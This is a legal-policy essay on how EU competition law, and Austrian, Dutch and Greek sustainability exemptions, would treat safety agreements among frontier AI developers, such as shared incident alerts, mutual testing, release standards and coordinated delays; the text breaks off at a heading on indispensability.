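# Austrian, Dutch and Greek competition exemptions for sustainability as models for AI safety agreements

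## How EU competition law judges agreements between rivals

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree with one another. It mainly targets cartels, in which competitors fix prices or divide up customers, but it covers all kinds of agreements, including those meant to benefit the public. Manufacturers who agree to pollute less, or to stop selling a wasteful product, may break it. Austria, the Netherlands and Greece each allow some agreements of this kind when they promote sustainability. AI developers face a similar problem with safety, because a promise among them to run certain tests before releasing a system, or to hold a system back, is also an agreement between competitors. Whether any of the three national models could protect such a promise depends first on the EU rule that takes precedence over them.

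### The prohibition

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. Its examples include fixing prices, sharing markets, and limiting or controlling "production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement that breaks the rule is void, and the companies risk fines. The rule also covers informal understandings in which rivals knowingly replace the risks of competing with cooperation.

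The European Commission, the EU's executive and chief competition enforcer, explains how it applies the article in its *Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), which cover agreements between competitors, known to lawyers as "horizontal" agreements. The article applies to agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. A restriction by object is an agreement that is harmful by its nature, such as one to fix prices or limit output. Once an authority has established such an object, it need not prove that the agreement affected the market. The EU courts interpret this category narrowly, and examine an agreement's content, its aims and its economic and legal context before placing it there.

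If the companies support with evidence their claim that the agreement's main aim is sustainability, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the authority has to examine its effects. Companies cannot use a sustainability aim to disguise price fixing, market sharing or a limit on output or innovation.

Every other agreement restricts competition only if it has, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse effect on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. To assess this, the authority compares the market under the agreement with how it would have been without it. It considers how much market power the companies hold, how much of the market they cover, how far the agreement limits their independent decisions, and what sensitive information they exchange. Agreements between competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less normally fall outside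 the prohibition, unless they restrict competition by object. Some cooperation raises no concern, such as a joint campaign to tell customers about the environmental harm their consumption causes, or a shared database of suppliers' labour practices that leaves each company free to buy where it likes.

An agreement between rivals can fall under the prohibition even if it isn't a cartel, as one of the Commission's worked examples shows. All the producers of washing machines, who together hold almost 100% of the market, agree to phase out the three lowest energy classes within two years. Machines in those classes make up about 35% of sales. The producers don't fix prices, and each still designs and sells its own machines. But buyers have fewer models to choose from, and the average person who used to buy one of the cheaper, phased-out models now pays at least €40 to €70 more. The Commission concludes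 that the agreement probably restricts competition by its effects.

### The four conditions for exemption

The producers can still defend the agreement under the third paragraph of Article 101, which exempts restrictive agreements that meet all four of its conditions. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), these conditions are exhaustive (Article 101 was then numbered Article 81), so an authority may not add a fifth. Other goals of the EU treaties count only to the extent that they fit under one of the four.

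The first condition is that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. Lawyers call these improvements efficiencies, a term that includes cleaner production and better products. The washing-machine agreement meets this condition because the average machine on sale uses less electricity and water. The companies have to substantiate the gain. If they claim to reduce water pollution, for example, they must explain how and estimate by how much.

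Second, the restrictions must be indispensable to the gain. In the example, the producers had already tried advertising the efficient models, without success, because many buyers found it hard to weigh lower bills later against a higher price now. The European Commission also accepts that companies may need an agreement when the first to act would bear costs that its rivals avoid, since each may otherwise wait for the others. This argument recurs wherever companies cooperate for a public benefit. Where the law already obliges each company to do something, they do not usually need an agreement to comply, although they may need one to reach a substantially higher standard than the law sets.

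The third condition is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. The machines in the example last at least five years. The average buyer recovers the higher purchase price through lower bills within one to two years, and the overwhelming majority do so within four.

Finally, the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. Here the producers still compete on price and innovation, and only the range of models has shrunk. The European Commission's 2004 and 2023 guidelines differ in emphasis on this condition. Under the 2004 guidelines, an agreement fails if it removes competition "in one of its most important expressions", such as price competition or innovation in new products. Companies that compete mainly through new products would find that hard to satisfy. The 2023 guidelines allow an agreement to cover a whole industry if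 the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important parameter, and they accept a temporary loss of competition if it has no effect after it ends.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it

The example is based on a real case. In October 1997 CECED, the European association of appliance makers, asked the Commission to approve an agreement to stop producing and importing the least efficient washing machines. The Commission approved it in January 2000, and the approval lasted until the end of 2001, according to a record kept by the EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2004). The companies waited more than two years, but they got a formal decision they could rely on.

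Companies can no longer count on obtaining a decision exempting their agreement. Regulation 1/2003, which has governed enforcement since May 2004, replaced prior approval with self-assessment. An agreement is lawful for as long as it meets the four conditions for exemption and unlawful if it does not, whether or not an authority has issued a decision. The companies and their lawyers must assess this themselves, and they may learn that they were wrong only when an authority investigates or somebody sues.

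The authority or claimant must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and the companies must then prove that it meets all four conditions. Uncertainty about the conditions therefore counts against the companies, which fail if they cannot credibly estimate the size of a benefit, even a real one. Official encouragement does little to protect them, because they escape liability only where public authorities have required the agreement or reinforced its effects. The European Commission offers informal guidance on individual sustainability agreements that raise novel or unresolved questions.

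### The fair share condition

Most of the argument over sustainability concerns the third condition, because the benefits of cleaner production go largely to people who never buy the product. "Consumers" in Article 101(3) means the direct and indirect customers of the companies concerned, including businesses that use the product as an input. The European Commission reads "fair share" as full compensation, meaning that these customers as a group must end up no worse off than without the agreement, though individual customers may lose. The companies must discount benefits that arrive later and also make up for the losses that customers bear in the meantime.

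The Commission weighs benefits and harms within the market that the agreement affects. It normally disregards benefits to people outside that market, which are called out-of-market benefits. It makes an exception where two markets are related and the people who gain are substantially the same as the people who lose. When three airlines defended their cooperation on flights between Frankfurt and New York, the Commission considered gains on connecting routes, but it counted only those that reached passengers who also flew between Frankfurt and New York.

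In the European Union's *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement* (2023), a note to the OECD, the Commission gives five reasons for holding to this line:

- Buyers could bear all of the harm while the companies, or strangers, took all of the gain.
- Once full compensation goes, nothing in Article 101(3) indicates how much less would be enough.
- Benefits in remote and unrelated markets would have to enter the calculation, which would make cases harder to predict.
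- Competition authorities would have to balance higher prices against the climate, social welfare or freedom of expression, and they have neither the expertise nor the democratic mandate to do so.
- National authorities would drift apart in how they apply the same treaty article.

The first objection mostly restates the principle in dispute, and a legislature or a court could answer the second by choosing a figure. The objection about mandate is harder to answer, at least where the authority itself has to decide how much a public benefit is worth.

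Advocates of a wider test rely on the treaties, which require the EU to build environmental protection into all its policies. The Commission replies that the treaties also require it to take account of employment, social protection, consumer protection and animal welfare, and that it has no legal ground for favouring one of these over the rest. Advocates can also point to the CECED decision. The agreement covered producers and importers with more than 95% of the market and ended sales of models that made up 10 to 11% of machines sold. The Commission found that buyers would soon recover the extra cost, which would have been enough to show that consumers received a fair share of the benefits. It added that the environmental benefits to society would give consumers a fair share "even if no benefits accrued to individual purchasers of machines". It now treats that remark as unnecessary to the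 outcome.

The EU courts have not directly decided whether benefits to people outside a market can justify harm to buyers within it. The closest case is the *Asnef-Equifax* judgment of 2006, about a shared register of borrowers' credit histories, in which the Court of Justice held that the overall effect on consumers "in the relevant markets" must be favourable. The Commission takes this as support for requiring full compensation of buyers, and the wording is hard to reconcile with counting outsiders' gains, but the Court had not been asked to weigh such gains. Colangelo (2024), in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*, places the dispute within a larger one over whether competition law should serve non-economic aims at all. In Britain, which is no longer bound by EU law, the competition authority counts the whole climate benefit of an agreement that combats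 climate change, but only in-market benefits for everything else, according to Lexgo's *Preventing environmental damage through sustainable cooperation* (2023).

### How the 2023 guidelines count benefits

The sustainability chapter of the *Horizontal Guidelines* keeps the requirement of full compensation but widens the range of benefits that may count towards it. The European Commission uses "sustainability" broadly, to include human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare as well as the climate. Companies may rely on any combination of three kinds of benefit.

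Individual use value benefits are those consumers get from using the product, such as lower running costs for a washing machine or better taste in vegetables grown with organic fertiliser.

Individual non-use value benefits come from the buyer's concern for others. Some people pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood because they want forests to survive, even though the furniture itself is no better. The Commission treats their willingness to pay as a benefit to them, and therefore as a benefit within the market. Companies have to prove this benefit with evidence of what buyers prefer, usually from surveys, although what people say they prefer may differ from what they buy.

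Collective benefits reach a wider part of society whether or not buyers care about them. The Commission counts these benefits only if the buyers and the beneficiaries overlap. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their part of that benefit counts. People who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton mostly live far from the fields where the crop now needs less water and fertiliser, so the improvement there is not a collective benefit to them and can count only to the extent that they are willing to pay for it.

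To rely on a collective benefit the companies must describe it and give evidence that it has occurred or is likely to, define who receives it, show that the buyers substantially overlap with that group or belong to it, and show that the buyers' own part of it, with any other benefits they receive, outweighs their harm. As a sum, the test is

U + N + sC ≥ H

where H is the harm to buyers, U and N are their use and non-use benefits, C is the collective benefit and s is the fraction of C that reaches buyers.

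Suppose an agreement costs one million buyers €50 each, or €50 million in all, and produces cleaner air worth €400 million, spread evenly over a population of 40 million that includes them. The buyers' share of that benefit is one fortieth, or €10 million. Although society gains eight times what the buyers lose, the agreement fails unless the buyers gain another €40 million elsewhere. If the same €50 million cost had been spread over 20 million buyers, their share would have been €200 million and the agreement would have passed. Agreements on products that nearly everybody buys are therefore more likely to pass the test. The Commission warns that buyers and beneficiaries are less likely to overlap where a benefit is dispersed over a large section of society.

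The Commission also says it has little experience of measuring collective benefits, and promises more guidance once it has handled real cases. In the meantime, companies may use reports by public authorities or recognised academic bodies as evidence. Where no figures exist, they may rely on other proof of a clear, more than marginal, benefit to buyers. *A fair share of sustainability benefits for consumers* (2024), an article in the *European Competition Journal*, criticises the foundations and methods of both the non-use and the collective categories of benefit, and how they fit the case law. Jean-François Bellis, a Brussels competition lawyer, wrote in a 2023 column for PYMNTS that some companies had publicly said the new guidelines discouraged them from any sustainability cooperation with competitors.

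### Standards

Companies avoid this calculation if their agreement does not restrict competition. The clearest way to achieve that is a standard, in which competitors agree on requirements that their products or processes will meet. The European Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if it meets six conditions.

1. The process for developing it is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part.
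2. Companies that do not want to join have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. Participants may bind themselves to the requirements but remain free to apply higher ones.
4. They exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs.
5. Outsiders have effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, and can adopt the standard later.
6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants together hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

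The Commission calls this a "soft" safe harbour, and it can still intervene if a standard turns out to restrict competition appreciably. A standard outside the safe harbour is not presumed unlawful, but it needs an individual assessment. A concentrated industry will find the last condition difficult, since its members can meet it only if the standard costs customers little. In another of the Commission's examples, every breakfast-cereal producer agrees to cut the excess packaging in its boxes from around 15% to no more than 3%. Wholesale prices fall slightly, so the standard qualifies even though it covers the entire market.

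Competitors lose this protection, and restrict competition by object, if they agree how to pass the cost of a standard on to customers, put direct pressure on outsiders not to sell products that fall short of it, or agree to limit technical development to the legal minimum. The Commission also does not count an agreement as a standard if it limits the participants' output of the products concerned. Yet the Commission says that a standard may phase out plastics or coal-fired steel production, and the line between a phase-out and a limit on output is not obvious.

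### Three national responses

Under the Commission's reading, an agreement whose benefits go mostly to people outside the market remains hard to defend, however large those benefits are. Austria responded with a clause in its Cartel Act that, since 2021, has treated the fair share condition as met for certain ecological agreements. The law firm Luther notes that the Austrian authority published guidelines on the clause in September 2022. In ACM's *European Commission publishes new guidelines on competition and sustainability* (2023), the Dutch authority undertook to follow the Commission's guidelines and to deal with remaining differences, as far as possible, by choosing which cases to pursue. The Greek authority considers proposals case by case. Companies submit them through an online platform, and the head of the authority can issue a letter saying that there is no reason to act.

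## Safety agreements between AI developers and their legal risk

AI developers could cooperate on safety in ways ranging from warning one another about a flaw to halting development together. Article 101 treats these very differently, so the legal risk depends more on an agreement's terms than on its aim. Four hypothetical agreements between the same three companies cover most of the range.

### Four sample agreements

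Suppose three developers compete to sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Together they receive 70% of what customers in the EU spend on such models, and smaller rivals share the rest. They are considering four separate agreements. None of the agreements covers prices, and each developer would keep building and selling its own models.

| Agreement | What the developers promise | What they exchange or restrain | What it touches in Article 101(1) |
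|---|---|---|---|
| Alert agreement | To tell one another promptly about serious safety incidents and vulnerabilities | Technical information about failures and fixes | Exchange of sensitive information, if an alert reveals future plans |
| Testing agreement | To let the other two test each new model for dangerous capabilities before its release | Access to unreleased models, and the test results | Exchange of sensitive information about capabilities and release dates |
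| Release standard | To run a common minimum set of safety tests before releasing a model | The freedom to release without those tests; each developer still decides whether and when to release | Limits on technical development, and exclusion of rivals who cannot meet the standard |
| Delay agreement | Not to release a model above an agreed capability threshold, or train a more capable one, until safeguards are shown to work; this holds each affected model back by 90 days | The release of finished models and the training of new ones | Limits on production, technical development and investment |

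The developers' 70% market share is far above the EU's thresholds of 10% for agreements between competitors and 25% for its joint research and development exemption, so they can't benefit from either. In 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, recommended the research and development exemption as a model to the US competition agencies.

EU competition law can also apply to companies headquartered outside the EU. As Hua and Belfield explain in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), the European Commission can act against an agreement made abroad if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. The Commission can order the companies to stop and fine each one up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and anyone harmed by the agreement can sue for damages. Companies can break the law by reaching an agreement, even if they never carry it out.

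### Alerts, tests and standards

Hua and Belfield, a competition lawyer and an AI policy researcher, applied Article 101 to fourteen forms of cooperation under discussion at the time. These included incident sharing, staff exchanges, outside audits, common benchmarks and a clause committing a company to give away part of any extraordinary profits. They concluded that developers could avoid serious legal trouble by structuring their cooperation carefully. Their article predates the Commission's 2023 guidelines, and it discusses AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution as a prospect for the coming decades. But its reasoning about particular forms of cooperation still applies well to the sample agreements.

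The alert agreement carries the least risk. Each developer still decides alone what to charge, what to train and when to release, and an alert usually concerns something that has already gone wrong. A report of a past failure affects competition only if it reveals a rival's plans, for instance by describing technology that the rival will use in its next model. Hua and Belfield note that incident reports need to be recent to be useful, but recent reports are also the most revealing. They advise developers to publish the reports where possible. Otherwise developers should share only what is strictly necessary, preferably through a third party that aggregates the reports or removes names. Publishing a vulnerability may help attackers, so developers will often need the third party. If access to the alerts gives members a real competitive advantage, the group should also admit the smaller developers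 who hold the other 30%.

The testing agreement is riskier because developers learn more about a rival from its unreleased model than from a past incident. A developer that tests a rival's next model learns how capable it is and perhaps when it will go on sale, and could adjust its own plans. EU law can treat an information exchange that reduces uncertainty about competitors' behaviour as a restriction by object. The testers may also have to disclose some of their own technology to explain how they broke the model.

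Hua and Belfield consider these risks manageable if the companies exchange as little information as possible and share it only with a "clean team", a small group of staff who may use it only for the tests. An independent tester would reduce the risk further. They also warn that rivals who receive advance notice of a release should not gain the power to delay it. If the testers could veto a release, the testing agreement would partly become an agreement to delay releases.

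Under the release standard, the developers exchange little information, but they accept a limit on their conduct. Each has to spend time and money on tests it might have skipped. The main danger is to outsiders, because three large companies could design tests that only large companies can afford. Hua and Belfield therefore recommend that all competitors be able to take part in setting a standard, and to use it, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They see more risk in norms of withholding research or technology altogether, and prefer voluntary guidance. The Commission's soft safe harbour for standards would be attractive here, but Constantin points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) that it covers only sustainability.

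### The delay agreement

The delay agreement limits both production and technical development, which the prohibition lists as examples. The promise not to release keeps a finished product from customers for 90 days, and the promise not to train delays its successor. Hua and Belfield list output limits among the usual restrictions by object, along with payments to competitors to delay launching a product. The delay agreement involves no such payments, but customers still get the product later, and the suppliers who have agreed to wait account for 70% of the market.

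The closest case in Hua and Belfield's article is a promise in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI says it will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if that rival comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A company that slows its research entirely on its own initiative does not break Article 101, but if it slows down because of an understanding with a rival, a competition authority can treat the understanding and the slowdown as a single infringement. Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the same promise.

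Evidence of a genuine safety aim might still cast doubt on whether the agreement restricts competition by object, as evidence of a sustainability aim can, although this is untested for safety. The developers could also point to a threshold that outsiders can check, a delay that ends once the safeguards work, and continuing competition on price. These arguments might persuade an authority to examine the agreement's effects, but a 90-day delay to better models across most of the market would probably count as an appreciable effect.

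The agreement would then have to meet the four conditions for exemption. Hua and Belfield argue that the benefits must arise in the same product market as the harm, so the dispute over out-of-market benefits applies here too. If a delay prevents a serious accident or an attack, many of the people it protects will never have bought a frontier model.

The developers would also have to show that they could not achieve the same safety by acting alone. Economic theory gives them some support. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies that choose when to deploy a risky technology, and finds that the advantage of being first can lead them to deploy too early. This becomes more likely the more alike their technologies are. But in the same model, companies can also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. To rely on the model, developers would therefore need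 evidence that companies in their own market deploy too early.

### The debate in American law

Most of the recent legal writing concerns the United States, where section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written much of it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) concedes that most safety cooperation, including testing each other's models and sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. He argues that legal uncertainty still deters companies from cooperating, because an investigation is expensive even for those who win, and he proposes exemptions and official guidance to reduce that uncertainty.

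Pauses are the hard case. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer and the other participants all stop work on similar models until safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on what binds the developers to stop:

- If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
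- If the developers sign a contract to pause, a court could condemn it as a limit on output.
- If each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one model fails, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failure still halts another's output, though.
- If a law requires the pause, the companies are not conspiring when they comply.

The ranking should be much the same in the EU, where Article 101 also does not cover independent decisions and excuses conduct that public authorities have required.

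Felstead returned to the subject in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), published in June on the legal website Lawfare. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. Developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, verification and a penalty for defecting to make a joint pause hold. Felstead objects that these features also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The same difficulty arises under EU law. It gets worse as the group grows, but a pause protects people better the more of the industry it covers.

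Other parts of the argument apply only in the US. Courts there treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal "per se" and do not consider any justification for it. In the EU, companies can in theory seek an exemption for a restriction by object, although Hua and Belfield think they would struggle to get one.

The US Supreme Court has also rejected safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that a court might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risk. Safety arguments have a better chance under EU law, because a safer product can count as an improvement under the first condition for exemption. American companies can also be sued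 for three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue them even if the federal government decides not to prosecute.

### Proposals to pace development

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue publicly for slower development. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The same month, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI had paused its model training because of a security breach. Neither was an agreement between competitors, since the employees petitioned a government and OpenAI acted alone.

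In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down and let in independent evaluators. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026). Anthropic offered its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised within a day to give evaluators similar access, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". A company can admit evaluators without any agreement with its rivals, and Hua and Belfield recommended outside evaluation in place of mutual inspection. A shared understanding among rivals about the pace of development would be much harder to defend under competition law.

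In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. That wait is about as long as the one in the sample delay agreement, but the legal position is different because a statute would impose it on every developer. Congress may not pass such a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

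OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closer to the sample agreement. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only once they have shown adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If competitors agreed to this without legislation, they would be restricting their own technical development until they had shown adequate safeguards. The legal risk would be at least as high as for a 90-day delay.

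The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security commits companies to much less. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call is close to the alert agreement and should cause few problems if the companies choose carefully what they share. But the governments' signatures do not protect the companies, because official encouragement is not a defence under Article 101.

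### Evidence that the law deters cooperation

Anthropic has said for some time that the law is unclear. In a 2024 submission to a US agency, which Felstead quotes, it asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination is permissible. It wrote that greater clarity "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". In the quoted passages, Anthropic does not name any project it gave up because of the uncertainty.

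Another piece of evidence is a joint exercise in 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models, using only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, published on Lawfare in March, suggests that this was "potentially" because they feared that work on unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. This is a guess about their motives, and either company might equally have wanted to protect its trade secrets or keep an unfinished model secure.

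ICLE cites both Felstead's article and Anthropic's statement as signs of deterrence, so it adds no independent evidence on either. A Bloomberg report from April 2026, which ICLE also cites, is more useful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, about attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' outputs. They were unsure how much the law allowed them to share, and indicated that they would cooperate more if the rules were clearer. The uncertainty affected a real exchange, but the companies still went ahead with it, and they had a commercial reason to do so as well as a safety one.

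In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) summarises as a pact to shortchange paying customers. The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. It uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating,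 so a company that publicly asks for legal protection may give a claimant an argument. The case concerns only US law, but EU law also covers informal understandings, and a public proposal that rivals publicly accept could raise the same question in the EU.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for protection "a ruse". European companies have objected to the slowdown itself, according to Xinhua's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026). The French developer Mistral accused leading companies of using the moment to entrench their position and promote rules that hold back competitors. Black Forest Labs, a German start-up, warned that artificial thresholds would widen the gap between large developers and newcomers. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said that the leader had an obvious interest in slowing everybody behind it. Mistral and Black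 Forest Labs have their own interests, but a delay agreement among the three largest developers would deserve the suspicion that it was meant to protect their position.

Companies that request an exemption may face a real legal problem even if the exemption would also be convenient for them. There is little evidence that competition law has deterred developers from cooperating on alerts and testing. They have done so without an exemption, and at most uncertainty has limited what they share. There is a stronger case that the law deters them from agreeing to a binding delay. A careful lawyer would have advised against such an agreement even before *Buist*, and no group of leading developers is known to have signed one.

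### What the authorities have said

US enforcers have said more about AI cooperation than their European counterparts, but have settled little. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to lead in AI but warned companies about "information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). His department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked the public what new ones should contain. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, urged them to cover safety testing, standards and information sharing in AI. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

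Teresa Ribera, the European commissioner responsible for competition, called the September warnings "absolutely worrying", favoured regulation and pointed to the concentration of economic power, as Vélez reported in *Teresa Ribera considera “absolutamente preocupantes” los avisos de los gigantes* (2026). The title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* gives the European position, and the article reports a senior US official as saying that enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. An authority that believes competition makes AI safer will want strong evidence before it accepts that developers must compete less.

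Neither the Commission nor a national authority in the EU appears to have published an opinion on a safety agreement between AI developers. The Commission acted quickly during the pandemic, setting out conditions in April 2020 under which companies could cooperate to keep essential and scarce products available. Hua and Belfield thought this might lead it to apply the exemption more flexibly. But Constantin reported that when Amodei asked the US government for his waiver in September 2026, nobody had asked the EU for anything similar.

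## Austria: a statute that deems consumers to have had their share

Austria addressed the fair share condition through legislation. Section 1 of its Cartel Act prohibits restrictive agreements in much the same words as Article 101(1), and section 2(1) exempts those that meet the same four conditions. Since 10 September 2021, section 2(1) has ended with an extra sentence, the deeming rule. Under this rule, consumers are also "deemed to enjoy a fair share" of the gains from improving production, distribution or technology when these gains "contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". The quotations are from the English translation on the government's legal database, RIS's *Federal Cartel Act 2005* (2005).

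Companies still have to prove the other three conditions, and the sentence helps them only if their agreement does not affect trade between member states. Within those limits, an agreement can be lawful even if its benefits go mostly to people who never buy the product.

### From draft to statute

The sentence was a small part of a reform that also implemented an EU directive and changed the rules on mergers and digital platforms. The federal chancellery dates the first consultation to the summer of 2020 (Bundeskanzleramt, 2021). A draft followed in April 2021 (oesterreich.gv.at, *Kartell- und Wettbewerbsrechts-Änderungsgesetz 2021*, 2021). The Austrian bar association complained that it had only three and a half weeks to comment, and that the ministries had skipped their usual meetings with experts (ÖRAK, *Stellungnahme*, 2021). Ministers sent a revised bill to the cabinet on 16 June, and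 the lower house of parliament debated it on 7 July (Nationalrat minutes, *Umsetzung von EU-Richtlinien im Kartell- und Wettbewerbsrecht*, 2021).

The ministries made two important changes to the sentence after the consultation. One was to add the word "substantially". The draft, printed beside the existing law in the Austrian Parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, required only that an improvement contribute to a sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The ministries had already intended something similar, since according to ÖRAK the notes to the draft required the contribution to have a certain intensity.

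They also added the word "benefit" (*Gewinn*) because critics had objected that the first condition was unclear: was a purely ecological improvement enough, or did companies also need an economic one, such as lower costs? The government answered in its explanatory notes to the bill (*Erläuterungen*) that the ecological benefit is enough. A process that pollutes less water can now count as an improvement in production, even if the product is no better for its buyers. Some academic writers still think companies must also show an economic advantage, which is hard to reconcile with the notes.

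### The government's reasons

The explanatory notes give legal uncertainty as a main reason for the change. Lawyers disagreed about how far companies could rely on sustainability under Article 101, and according to the notes, this led companies to avoid sustainability agreements. The notes cite papers by the competition lawyers Julian Nowag and Simon Holmes in support, but do not name an Austrian project that companies had dropped. The government also wanted to support the European Green Deal, the EU's plan for a climate-neutral economy, and to influence the European debate about competition law and the climate. It accepted that competition law could not be the main tool against climate change.

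The justification for treating consumers as compensated is that a sustainable economy benefits the general public, including future generations, and the buyers of a product are part of that public. This shows that buyers receive something, but not that they receive enough to cover what they lose. Under the Commission's approach, an agreement can fail to qualify for an exemption because the buyers' share of a collective benefit is too small. The Austrian clause makes more sense as a political decision that buyers need not be fully compensated when the environment gains enough.

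### Fiction or presumption

The word "deemed" could create either a rebuttable presumption or a legal fiction. Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes that consumers have had their share until somebody proves otherwise. Under a legal fiction, the court treats the condition as met whatever the evidence. Proof that buyers lost more than they gained would therefore help a claimant only if the word creates a presumption.

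Austria's Federal Competition Authority reads the deeming clause as creating a legal fiction. Its 2022 guidelines on the clause, *Leitlinien zur Anwendung von § 2 Abs 1 KartG auf Nachhaltigkeitskooperationen*, use the verb *fingieren*, the German legal term for creating a fiction. Robertson, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called the rule a "presumption" in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, but did not suggest that anyone could rebut it. The Act's wording supports the authority's reading, because it makes no provision for proof to the contrary.

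Deeming consumers to have had their share makes less difference in practice than it seems to, because the companies must first prove a substantial contribution. The authority requires them to weigh buyers' losses against the ecological benefits as part of that proof, so a claimant can still use those losses to argue that the contribution was not substantial.

### Efficiency gains and the innovative step

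The authority's September 2022 guidelines split the exemption into five conditions, and companies must meet all of them. The authority lists indispensability fourth but examines it second, because an agreement that restricts competition more than necessary fails however much it helps the environment.

It first defines an efficiency gain as a better use of scarce resources that makes society as a whole better off. Moving money from customers to producers does not qualify. A gain can be a cost saving or something without a market price, such as less environmental damage. The gain can also come late, even to future generations, for example where the damage would otherwise be irreversible. Companies should normally be able to say when the gain will arrive, and they must describe it in a way that others can check.

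The government called this requirement the "innovative step". If all the producers of a polluting product agreed to raise their prices, sales and pollution would fall, but the producers would have improved neither their products nor the way they make them. At this first stage, the explanatory notes exclude agreements that only set prices or divide territories. Their examples of real improvements include filters for exhaust gas or waste water, joint distribution, and cars that emit less carbon dioxide. Transport operators may agree to switch to a cleaner fuel, but not to fix ticket prices.

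The notes add that serious restrictions, including agreements on quantities, cannot meet the conditions for exemption. The authority is slightly less strict, because it accepts that companies may try to justify a restriction by object, though it expects that they will hardly ever succeed. If an agreement has both a sustainability aim and an anticompetitive one, the companies must show that they are really pursuing and achieving the sustainability aim. The authority disregards a sustainability aim if it is uncertain whether the companies will achieve it.

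### Indispensability

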